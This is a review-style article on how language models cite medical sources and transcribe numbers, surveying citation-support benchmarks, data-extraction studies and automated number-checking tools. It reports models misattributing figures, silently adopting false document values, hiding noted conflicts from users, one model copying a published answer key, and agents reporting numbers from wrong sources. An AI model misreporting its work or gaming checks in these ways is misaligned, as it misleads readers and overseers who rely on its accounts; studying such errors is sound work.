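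The researchers tested GPT-4 with and without web search, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro. Only 40% to 70% of the links from the four models without search led to a valid page. GPT-4 with search did not have this problem, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement, as did about 90% of the worst model's answers.

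These two figures for GPT-4 with search show that the errors were concentrated in certain answers, so a reader can't safely assume that every answer has the same share of errors. If 30% of statements failed at random, an answer with four statements would pass only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Just over half of the answers passed, even though those in the sample the doctor checked averaged between four and five statements.

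The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers had at least one such statement, which is almost the same result as for the older GPT-4.

SourceCheckup passes a statement if any source in the answer supports it, even one that the model cited for something else, so a reader who checked only the nearest citation might find less support. An unsupported statement can also be true, since the model may have reproduced it correctly from its training data and cited the wrong page.

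### Citation precision and recall

Most newer tests report two scores. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by the sources they cite. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. The following invented review has ten factual statements and eleven citations.

| Statement | Citations | Citations that help | Fully supported? |
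|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One each | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | Two, one of them off-topic | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | Two, each covering half the statement | 2 | Yes |
| 8 | One, to a real paper with a different result | 0 | No |
| 9 | One, to a paper that does not exist | 0 | No |
| 10 | None | 0 | No |

- recall: 7 ÷ 10 = 70%
- precision: 8 ÷ 11 ≈ 73%

If scored only on whether the cited papers exist, this review would get 10 out of 11 (91%). The whole review would fail under SourceCheckup, which requires support for every statement.

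Suppose an editor deletes statements 8, 9 and 10. Recall rises to 7 out of 7 (100%) and precision to 8 out of 9 (89%). Neither score accounts for omissions, so both improve even if statement 10 was "the vaccine did not work in the first season" and deleting it makes the review more misleading.

The scores also depend on how strict the judge is. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep-research tools, gives an uncited factual statement zero for recall, but for precision it accepts a citation that supports only some of the statement's key points. Under these rules, if the paper cited for statement 8 supported half of it, precision would rise to 9 out of 11 (82%) and recall would stay at 70%.

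Tang and colleagues use "precision" to mean the share of references that exist, and Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli use it to mean the share that also appear in the human review. Their precision figures can't be compared with citation precision as defined here.

### Deep-research tools and newer models

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a search tool and asked them for research reports with citations. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. An LLM made the last two judgements. These are some of the results:

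| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links will nearly always reach a relevant page, which makes the report look more reliable than it is. About half the time, the pages GPT-5.4 cited did not support the facts they were cited for.

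The strict scoring makes the results in the last column look worse. A citation failed if the judge was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues list, because they report success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7%, which are possible with 30 questions but not with 130. These problems don't explain the whole difference between working links and supported facts, but they make the ranking of models with similar scores less certain.

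More searching made the results worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many pages, and Hirsch and colleagues also found that errors multiply when a tool combines sources. However, longer reports may also contain harder claims.

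Search does not always prevent invented links either. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems, mostly from 2025 or earlier. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 13.3% of the links from Google's deep-research tool were invented, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. Dead links to real pages that nobody archived would also count as invented, so some of these links may once have worked.

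A link to a long guideline is hard to check even when it supports the statement. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from four US guidelines and to put an exact quotation after each claim. A program checked whether the quotation was in the guideline, and an LLM judged whether it supported the whole claim.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports |
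|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

Claude Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of nearly every claim but often left out a detail, which might be a dose or a patient group, so its low score does not mean that most of its claims were wrong. These models received the relevant guideline sections and did not have to find them, so the test gives little evidence of how well they would search.

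### What reduces the errors

The most direct way to prevent fabricated references is to have the model search before writing, so that it can cite records it has retrieved. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, a summary by the SourceCheckup team, says that the problem of invalid links disappeared for the model with search. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers checked the references in answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. They verified all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical tool that retrieves papers. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references, and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 references only mentioned a guideline in general terms, which gives the reader little to look up.

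Researchers have also built retrieval systems for scientific and medical writing. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenScholar, which writes literature syntheses from retrieved papers. MedCite retrieves papers from PubMed, and according to Zhang and colleagues, its developers use an LLM as judge to score its citation recall and precision. These scores are more informative than a count of real references, because retrieval alone still left about 30% of statements unsupported in SourceCheckup.

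Another remedy is to check the finished text and correct what fails. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and let them replace bad links before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

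The program could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits or charged for access. GPT-5.1 also gave only about 11 links per question with the checker, compared with 46 in the researchers' main test. The two tests differed in other ways, but some of the improvement may come from giving fewer links. GPT-5.4's results also show that a link can work even when the source doesn't support the claim.

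Fixing poorly supported claims requires checking each one against its source. Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations for the claims that had failed. The share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4, so most of the missing evidence was already in the text these models had received. The share reached only 29.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, mainly because many of its claims initially had no exact quotation.

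Changes to the writing process have brought smaller gains. The two changes that Hirsch and colleagues made to AI-Q, which also improved recall, raised its citation precision by 3 to 7 percentage points.

If no source supports a statement, the remaining choices are to narrow it or delete it. Narrowing is usually safer. For example, "The vaccine gives two years of protection" might become "one trial found protection in the second season, after a booster", which is supported by the source and more informative. Deletion removes the error but may also remove a true caveat that the model had cited badly, and the automatic scores would still improve.

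Tools that verify references also make mistakes. *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares such tools, notes that the machine-learning conference ICLR screened its 2026 submissions automatically and reported a significant rate of false alarms. A person still needs to check a flagged reference before anyone calls it fabricated.

### How often human writers get it wrong

In their Lancet letter, Topaz and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. This is close to the 30% of statements that SourceCheckup found unsupported, but the first figure counts references rather than statements, and an error in a reference can be anything from a misspelt name to a source that contradicts the text. A fair comparison would put human and model reviews of the same topic through the same check.

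The news coverage of the audit shows how easily people make such errors. CIDRAP calls the letter a systematic review, which it is not. It also says that 91% of 2,564 affected papers had one or two fabricated references and that 246 had at least three. Both 91% and 2,564 are real figures, but the numbers add up only if 2,564 papers had one or two fabricated references, which is 91% of 2,810 affected papers.

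Human writers seem much less likely than language models to invent a paper. Before LLMs were widely used, the share of unmatched references in the four archives was low and stable, and Zhao and colleagues traced the cases they inspected mostly to formatting problems and works missing from the databases. Models with search now invent papers less often too, so misreported sources are the larger problem for both human writers and these models.

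### What a correct citation can still hide

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Citation precision and recall measure only the second. A review that correctly cited the Lima trial for its 61% figure would score perfectly on both measures, even if it omitted the −4% figure from the first season.

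The choice of sources can be one-sided even when every citation is correct. Zhao and colleagues examined the genuine references in papers that also contained unmatched ones. Compared with the references in similar papers, these were more often to work by prolific, highly cited authors. If LLMs suggested many of these references, as the researchers suspect, a review could pass every citation check and still omit a small trial by a little-known team.

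A well-supported sentence can also repeat a mistake in its source. If a model copies the doubtful interval for Dukoral from the Cochrane review and cites the review, a judge will find the same numbers there and mark the statement as supported.

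## How do numbers change between a paper and a model's summary?

A summary can cite the right paper and still get its numbers wrong. The best evidence comes from data extraction, the step of a systematic review in which someone copies each study's details and results into a form. Researchers can give the same papers to a language model and compare its entries with a checked set. Summarizing is less structured because no form specifies which numbers to include, but both tasks require the model to find a value and correctly report what it measures.

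*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a result by its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and analysis conditions. A *misattributed number* has the right digits but is reported with at least one of these details wrong.

### Six kinds of error

Each made-up sentence below misreports the Dukoral trial in Peruvian recruits or omits details about it. The trial found cholera in 2 of 710 vaccinated men and 14 of 716 who received a placebo.

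| Error | Example | What the trial supports |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | "Efficacy was 70% after three years" | The trial lasted about five months |
| Altered value | "Efficacy was 68%" | 86% |
| Right value, wrong group or outcome | "The vaccine prevented 86% of infections without symptoms" | 86% is for cholera; the figure for infections without symptoms is 42% |
| Relative risk without a baseline | "The vaccine cut the risk by 86%" | The risk fell from about 20 to 3 per 1,000 |
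| Lost denominator or interval | "Two vaccinated recruits caught cholera" | 2 of 710, with an efficacy interval of 37% to 97% |
| Wrong unit or direction | "Follow-up averaged 18 months" or "cholera was commoner in the vaccinated group" | 18 weeks; cholera was commoner in the placebo group |

The sentences that lack a baseline, denominator or interval are true but incomplete, and the others are false. The misattributed 86% is probably the hardest error to notice, because anyone who searches the trial report for "86%" will find the number there.

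Mislabeling a number can also distort a meta-analysis. Tu and colleagues warn that people who extract data often confuse the standard error with the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, so for 100 people a standard deviation of 10 gives a standard error of 1. If someone enters that 1 as the standard deviation, the software calculates a standard error of 0.1. The simplest meta-analyses weight each result by 1 divided by the standard error squared, so this result would get a hundred times the weight it should.

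### Copying numbers out of trials

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models on 36 studies behind a Japanese guideline for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models had to fill 504 cells with background information, such as the study design and the patients' characteristics, and 208 cells with outcome data, such as deaths. The researchers ran the extraction three times, two to six weeks apart. Two reviewers compared the results with data that members of the guideline group had extracted by hand.

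| Model | Background cells without error | Outcome cells without error | Outcome cells consistent across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% | 65.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% | 56.9% |

All three models did worse on outcomes than on background, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. A background cell passed if about 80% of its information was correct, while an outcome cell passed only if its numbers had no errors. The researchers also ran the test in 2024 with models from that year, and newer models do better.

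Most of the errors were omissions. In the first session, with the original prompt, the three models had a combined 624 outcome cells to fill. In 224 of these they missed data that was in the paper, in 17 they gave incorrect data, and in 5 they invented data. The "incorrect" category covers both altered numbers and numbers taken from the wrong group, outcome or time point. A reader can easily see an empty cell in a form, but has no way to notice a result missing from a summary.

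Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, found much the same pattern when they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, on 58 randomised trials on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. Depending on the model and the prompt, the models found 52% to 84% of the required values (recall) for basic study information and 21% to 76% for statistical results. Of roughly 22,000 errors across all the tests, 87.8% were missing values, 10.3% were wrong values and 0.7% were wrong units. In one case, a model gave the size of the control group as 32 when it was 17. In another, a model reported that 10% of all participants were male, when the form required the figure for the treatment group, which was 5%.

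Both teams tried to improve the results by changing the prompt. Oami and colleagues told the models to think step by step, or to find and fix problems in their own answers. This made little difference, except that self-checking raised Gemini's outcome score from 27.8% to 63.0%, though both figures have very wide confidence intervals. Li and colleagues found that self-checking raised recall by only about 2 percentage points on average, while prompts written for each medical topic, which named the outcomes to look for, raised it by about 15.

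Newer models have been more accurate. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in children and teenagers, and 48 fields to fill in for each. Both models correctly filled in every field about the study itself, such as its authors and design. For outcomes, GPT-5.2 was fully correct in 97 of 112 fields (87%) and Gemini in 101 (90%). When both models fell short on an outcome, their answers were usually incomplete rather than wrong. For example, an incomplete answer gave the right average without the range, or the right count without the percentage, so many of these errors belong in the "lost denominator or interval" row.

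This study itself contains a numerical error. The abstract reports that at least one of the two models was fully correct in 365 of the 384 fields (95.1%), and the researchers use this to recommend running both models before a person checks the results. But their counts for the separate groups of fields add up to 339, or 88.3%. Both models gave incomplete answers in 28 fields, and comparing the answers would mostly not reveal the problem. The test was also small, and the only grader, a surgeon in training, knew that the answers came from the models.

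Models sometimes report outcomes more accurately than study characteristics. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, accuracy was 62.8% for study characteristics and 84.2% for the use of health services, but about a quarter of the cost figures were wrong. "Study characteristics" can mean an author's name or a complicated set of entry criteria, so an average for that category is hard to interpret unless the researchers list the fields.

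A model can get most entries right and still make mistakes on most papers. Sollini, Pini and colleagues, in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, asked models to fill in 11 entries for each of 18 papers on a prostate-cancer treatment. DeepSeek R1 got 93.4% of the entries right and none completely wrong, but its entries were free of faults for only 7 of the 18 papers. ChatGPT o4-mini-high got 50% of the entries right. The researchers could not test Grok because it searched the web, found their published review and reproduced the table they were using as the answer key.

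### What "100% accurate" can mean

An extraction tool's accuracy score is only informative if the fields it fills in include the numbers that a review needs. Ishikane and colleagues reported 100% accuracy in a randomised trial of a tool for reviews of emerging infections. The tool used OpenAI's o3 model to fill in seven fields: filename, theme, category, time, place, person and a short summary. None was specifically for an effect estimate, a denominator or the definition of an outcome. Challener and O'Horo (2026) criticise the trial in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System…"*, pointing out that a paper's abstract alone would be enough to fill in all seven fields.

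The tool also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. Challener and O'Horo rebuilt the tool from the published code and ran it on the four papers they could identify. Two of these were narrative reviews with no results section. In a study of drug resistance in mpox, the results ran from character 7,689 to 13,107, so the model received less than half of them. In a study of the mpox vaccine JYNNEOS, the model's text ended at the heading of the first table.

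The scoring missed errors even in the simple fields. Ishikane and colleagues scored one trial participant's summary of the JYNNEOS study as accurate, although it said enrollment began in April 2022 and the study's title gives August. The summary also reported 309 vaccinated patients, but the 309 were the people with mpox in a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with people who don't.

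Nobody tested the tool on extracting results, so the comment does not show that it was bad at this. Cutting the papers short may have made the model look worse than it would have with the full text. Challener and O'Horo recommend repeating the trial with complete papers, fields for numerical results and independent checks against the source.

### What experts notice

Scientists should be well placed to spot wrong numbers in text about their own work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system for research papers and had two scientists ask it 68 questions about their own papers. The team used the scientists' feedback to develop a classification of errors, which eventually had 20 kinds in seven categories, including incorrect answers and invented content.

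In one answer, the system reported differences between two sets of measurements as "less than 2%" and "as large as 16%", but the paper gave a range of 1% to 14%. In other answers it invented performance figures, cited page 13 of a ten-page article and referred to table 19 in a paper with four tables.

The team then asked ten more scientists to judge answers about their own papers, first without guidance and then with a checklist based on the classification. Only one reported an invented statistic without guidance, and the checklist led to no more reports of invented statistics. Eight reported answers that were broadly right but wrong in details such as values or terms, and all ten reported misinterpretations.

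The table counts scientists who reported an error, not answers that contained one, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate or to conclude that invented statistics are rare. The scientists were also reading the answers for the first time while thinking aloud, and might not have remembered every figure in their papers. The checklist did help with citations, raising reports of invented citation details from one to eight. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small model that is now well out of date, so the study is a better guide to what experts overlook than to how current models perform.

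### Why numbers go wrong

A model may have learned a different value in training from the one in the paper. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how six models handle such conflicts, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records. They asked each question without a document, then with the correct document, then with versions in which they had changed the answer. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, the models kept their remembered answer in only 4% to 7% of cases. They made the opposite mistake much more often, adopting the document's false answer in 31% to 63% of cases where their memory was right.

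Whether a model used the number on the page depended partly on how plausible that number looked. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The correct page gave 30 mg, and with that page GPT-4o answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the page to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. Rejecting implausible numbers is useful against misprints but could do harm when a true result is surprising, such as the −4% efficacy in the first season near Lima, although *ClashEval* did not test trial results.

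These models are old, but newer ones also tend to follow the document. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that current models usually adopted the document's answer when it conflicted with what they had learned, except on a set of plainly false claims. GPT and Claude models kept their own answer most often. The most common pattern was to adopt the document's answer without mentioning any conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in their explanation to the user. A model writing a review is therefore more likely to copy an error from a paper than to overrule a correct figure.

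A model may report the wrong number when a source contains several similar ones. A trial report, for instance, may give dozens of percentages for different groups, outcomes and dates. In *ClashEval*, models given the correct page answered 60% to 86% of drug-dose questions correctly, compared with at least 93% of questions about names, probably because a page about a drug lists several doses for different conditions and ages. Adding four similar documents lowered accuracy further. For example, Claude Opus fell from 83% to 72% on drug doses.

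Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, studied this problem more directly by testing GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields. The tasks ranged from extracting single facts to extracting complete records, each of which had to combine two variables, the statistical method, any conditions and the effect size. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.70 for sample sizes and 0.00 for complete records.

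In the two tasks with the most parts to match, 21.6% of the wrong records linked a real pair of variables to an unrelated method, effect size or condition. This error was most common with papers that used the same variables in several analyses. In the tasks that required pairs of variables, 15.5% of the wrong answers swapped the supposed cause and the outcome.

The zero needs some caution because Tan and D'Souza also report that the models found 45% of the complete records in papers with up to five results and 32% in papers with more than 30. The zero and these percentages can't both be true under the same scoring rule, so the drop in papers with more results is more informative than the absolute figures. GPT-5.2 also did far better in the knee-surgery study, where it had a fixed list of fields to fill and a setting that allowed more reasoning. Tan and D'Souza instead asked for every association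 in a paper.

**Tables flattened into text.** A number in a table gets its meaning from its row and column, and software that converts a PDF to plain text can lose that layout. The cholera counts from the two seasons near Lima might come out as "17 16 13 32", without showing which belong to the vaccine group. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, an early comparison, stresses the importance of reading PDFs accurately. According to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the plan for a new trial, GPT-4 did worse than Claude 2 in that comparison mainly because it was less able to analyse PDFs. But better conversion won't solve the whole problem. Models still mixed up the analyses when Tan and D'Souza kept the rows and columns of their tables.

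**Language models can favor low digits.** Numbers in ordinary text start with 1 about 30% of the time and with 9 less than 5% of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found a similar pattern in a large collection of training text. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models produced too many low digits, and when Mistral-7B made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be low. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list, 8.26, but used the number before it, 1.81.

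Disabling a few of the internal units that favoured particular digits corrected some of the errors, which suggests that digit bias contributes to them. The bias is modest, however, with the digit 1 often making up just over 12% of Mistral's digits instead of the expected 10%. Shao and colleagues tested small models on arithmetic, so digit bias is only a possible cause of altered values in summaries.

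### Do people make fewer mistakes?

Human reviewers also get many numbers wrong. In a review of existing research, *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) found error rates of up to 50%. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites one study that found errors in 20 of 34 Cochrane reviews, and another that found error rates of up to 77% for outcomes. Human reviewers, like models, seem to make the most errors on outcomes. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* cites a lower error rate of 17% (1,762 of 10,386) across 201 reviews of side effects.

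Researchers define errors differently, so these rates can't be compared directly with the models' scores. Many human errors also have little effect on the conclusions. In the replication study, researchers repeated the first meta-analysis in each of ten reviews. They could not fully reproduce half of the meta-analyses based on yes-or-no outcomes, but none of the new results differed meaningfully from the original. Mathes and colleagues, however, report that errors often affected the estimated effects.

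Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, and several teams have asked whether a model could replace one of them. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 92.4% of the model's answers were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were completely false. False answers were more common when the paper did not report the item, so the model may be more likely to invent a value when the paper doesn't give one. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* that 4% of the data extracted by ChatGPT and Elicit, a research tool, was invented.

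*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct comparison with human work. In six systematic reviews already under way, one group extracted data in the usual way, while in the other, Claude extracted the data and a person checked it. The comparison covered 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies.

| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
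|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The difference in accuracy is small, and judging the errors was somewhat subjective, but there is no sign that using Claude made the data worse. Missing data was the most common error in both groups.

These results come from a model and a person working together, so they don't show how accurate Claude would have been alone. They support using a model to draft data that someone then checks against the papers, but are much weaker support for trusting the numbers in an unchecked summary.

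## Can each number be traced to its source automatically?

Checking a model's numbers by hand means finding each one in its source paper. This is slow, so several research teams have tried to automate it. The simplest tools test whether the numbers in a text are consistent with each other, which doesn't require the source.

### Testing a text against itself

GRIM, short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, tests whether an average is possible for a given number of people. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, explain it with an invented study in which 28 students rated their belief in flying pigs from 1 to 7, with an average of 5.19. Each answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too:

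- 5.19 × 28 = 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146
- 145 ÷ 28 = 5.18
- 146 ÷ 28 = 5.21

No total gives 5.19, so either the average or the number of students is wrong. The test doesn't show which, or what the right value is. It works only on whole-number data from small groups, meaning fewer than 100 people for an average with two decimals or fewer than 1,000 for a percentage with one. Brown and Heathers could apply it to 71 of 260 psychology articles, and 36 of those had at least one apparently impossible average. They obtained the data for nine articles and confirmed a reporting error in every one.

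The cholera trial in Peruvian recruits shows one error that such a test would catch and one that it would miss. Of the 716 men who received a placebo, 14 fell ill, or 1.96%. A summary that gave 1.9% would fail, because no number of cases among 716 men rounds to 1.9%; 13 cases make 1.8% and 14 make 2.0%. But a summary that wrongly reported that 2.0% of the 710 *vaccinated* men fell ill, when the true figure is 0.3%, would pass, because 14 of 710 is also 2.0%.

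A program called statcheck checks the p-values reported for significance tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The program recalculates it from the reported test statistic and degrees of freedom (which depend mainly on the sample size), then compares it with the printed value, allowing for rounding. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on articles from eight journals. Half of the articles with tests the program could read had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an error that could change whether a result counted as significant.

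The program reads only tests written in the exact style of the American Psychological Association, and it misses most tables. It found 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand from one set of articles. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* describes another comparison, in which it found 57.9%. Reviews contain even fewer tests that it can read. When Polanin and Nuijten ran it on 402 meta-analyses for *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* (2018), they found readable tests in only 87, typically about four in each. The main Dukoral result is a risk ratio with an interval, so the program would have no test to recalculate.

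Language models can widen the range of such checks. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system in which two models from different developers read a PDF, list its numerical statements and record where each number appears. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic. The system has eleven kinds of check, including whether a table column adds up and whether the abstract agrees with the body. Such a check could have caught the error in the knee-surgery study whose abstract reported 365 correct fields when its own counts add up to 339. But a number copied from the wrong group often doesn't conflict with anything else in the text, so finding that error requires the source.

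### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared numbers in papers written by AI agents with their sources. The agents were reporting their own experiments, not reviewing published literature, so the sources were the result files on their computers. The papers came from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences.

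An LLM judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for research integrity. Its detailed verdicts suggest more mundane problems than the fabrication some commentators described. The paper did not match the code in 52% of the relevant checks, and numbers could not be traced to recorded results in 38%. Papers failed only 1% of checks for values written directly into the code.

To see what was wrong with the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 of them from 18 papers. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable to the right result, 47 came from the wrong source, and 6 had no source in the files. Wrong sources account for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers. They deliberately included many easily verified numbers in the sample, and correcting for this lowers that share to 81%.

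The numbers with wrong sources were wrong in different ways. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another credited its own method with the score of the method it was meant to beat. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. An agent could have calculated the six numbers with no source without saving them, or quoted them from another paper, so they were not necessarily invented.

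This pattern makes the obvious automatic check, searching the files for the number, unreliable. A match shows that the number appears in the files but doesn't establish where it came from. The search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because result files hold so many values that even a false number usually matches one. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered values still appeared in the files.

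Their own checker uses no language model. It takes each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and applies three tests:

1. **Value match.** The checker looks for entries in the result files that round to the printed number. A printed 8.04% can match a stored 0.0804.
2. **Context score.** It compares the words around the number with the words that label each matching entry, such as a column heading or file name. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(number of different words in the two sets together × number of words around the claim). If a claim has eight words around it, an entry has five, and they share three, the score is 3 ÷ √(10 × 8) ≈ 0.34. The minimum is 0.12.
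3. **Decoys.** It repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers. For 0.8749 these run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The real number must score higher than every decoy, because a false number that scores as well would show that the match could be a coincidence.

A number is *certified* if it passes all three tests, *unattributed* if its value appears in the files but fails one of the other tests, and *untraced* if its value doesn't appear at all or appears only in bulk raw data.

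One agent wrote that the entropy in a physics simulation rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one, 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for part of its model. This value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, so the checker marked the number "unattributed". The human labels agree with both verdicts, although the second number scored only 0.01 below the threshold.

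Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were traceable (92%, with an interval of 84% to 97%). On papers the researchers had set aside for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. The trade-off is low coverage, since the checker certified only an estimated 23% of the numbers in the papers.

Most of the other 77% are not errors. In the labelled sample, the checker left 126 numbers uncertified, and 80 of them were traceable. A reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" might therefore accuse someone of inventing a number that is in their files. Often the checker had found the right entry, but the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words lowered the score. In other cases a vaguely labelled line in a log scored higher than the true source.

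Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers and asked it to judge each number. These are the results for all 211 numbers:

| Check | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 100% | 94% |
| Three-part checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

The model is far better than the checker at recognising traceable numbers, but it accepts nearly three times as many untraceable ones. The two work best together, and in the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable. The model received only the candidate sources that the checker had found, so its results don't show how well it would search alone.

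Both labellers belonged to the research team. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier answers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The true precision may therefore be a little below 92%. The checker also tests only where a number came from, so it can certify a number from a badly designed experiment.

### Recalculating a number as the model writes it

Searching for a source afterwards is difficult partly because the writer has not recorded which source it used. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, have the agent record this as it writes. For every number it adds or changes, the agent writes a *recipe*, a few lines of code that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. A program then runs the recipe and accepts the number if three conditions hold:

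- The result rounds to the printed number.
- The recipe reads original data files that nobody has changed since the session began. Notes and drafts don't count.
- The recipe neither contains the printed number nor rounds anything, so the agent can't simply type in the answer.

If the text gives an accuracy of 84.8% but the recipe returns 81.8421%, the program sends the agent the calculated value and an instruction to check that the recipe matches the sentence before correcting the number.

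Rerunning recipes caught errors that searching for a matching stored value missed. Nguyen and Bagci took a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had written while revising papers, and two models independently agreed that 13 were wrong. Rerunning recipes caught 12 of these, and the search caught one. The search did badly because agents often calculate something new, such as an average over files that nobody had summarised, and a correct new result may match no stored value. The search also wrongly flagged 22 of 193 correct numbers, and rerunning recipes wrongly flagged 24.

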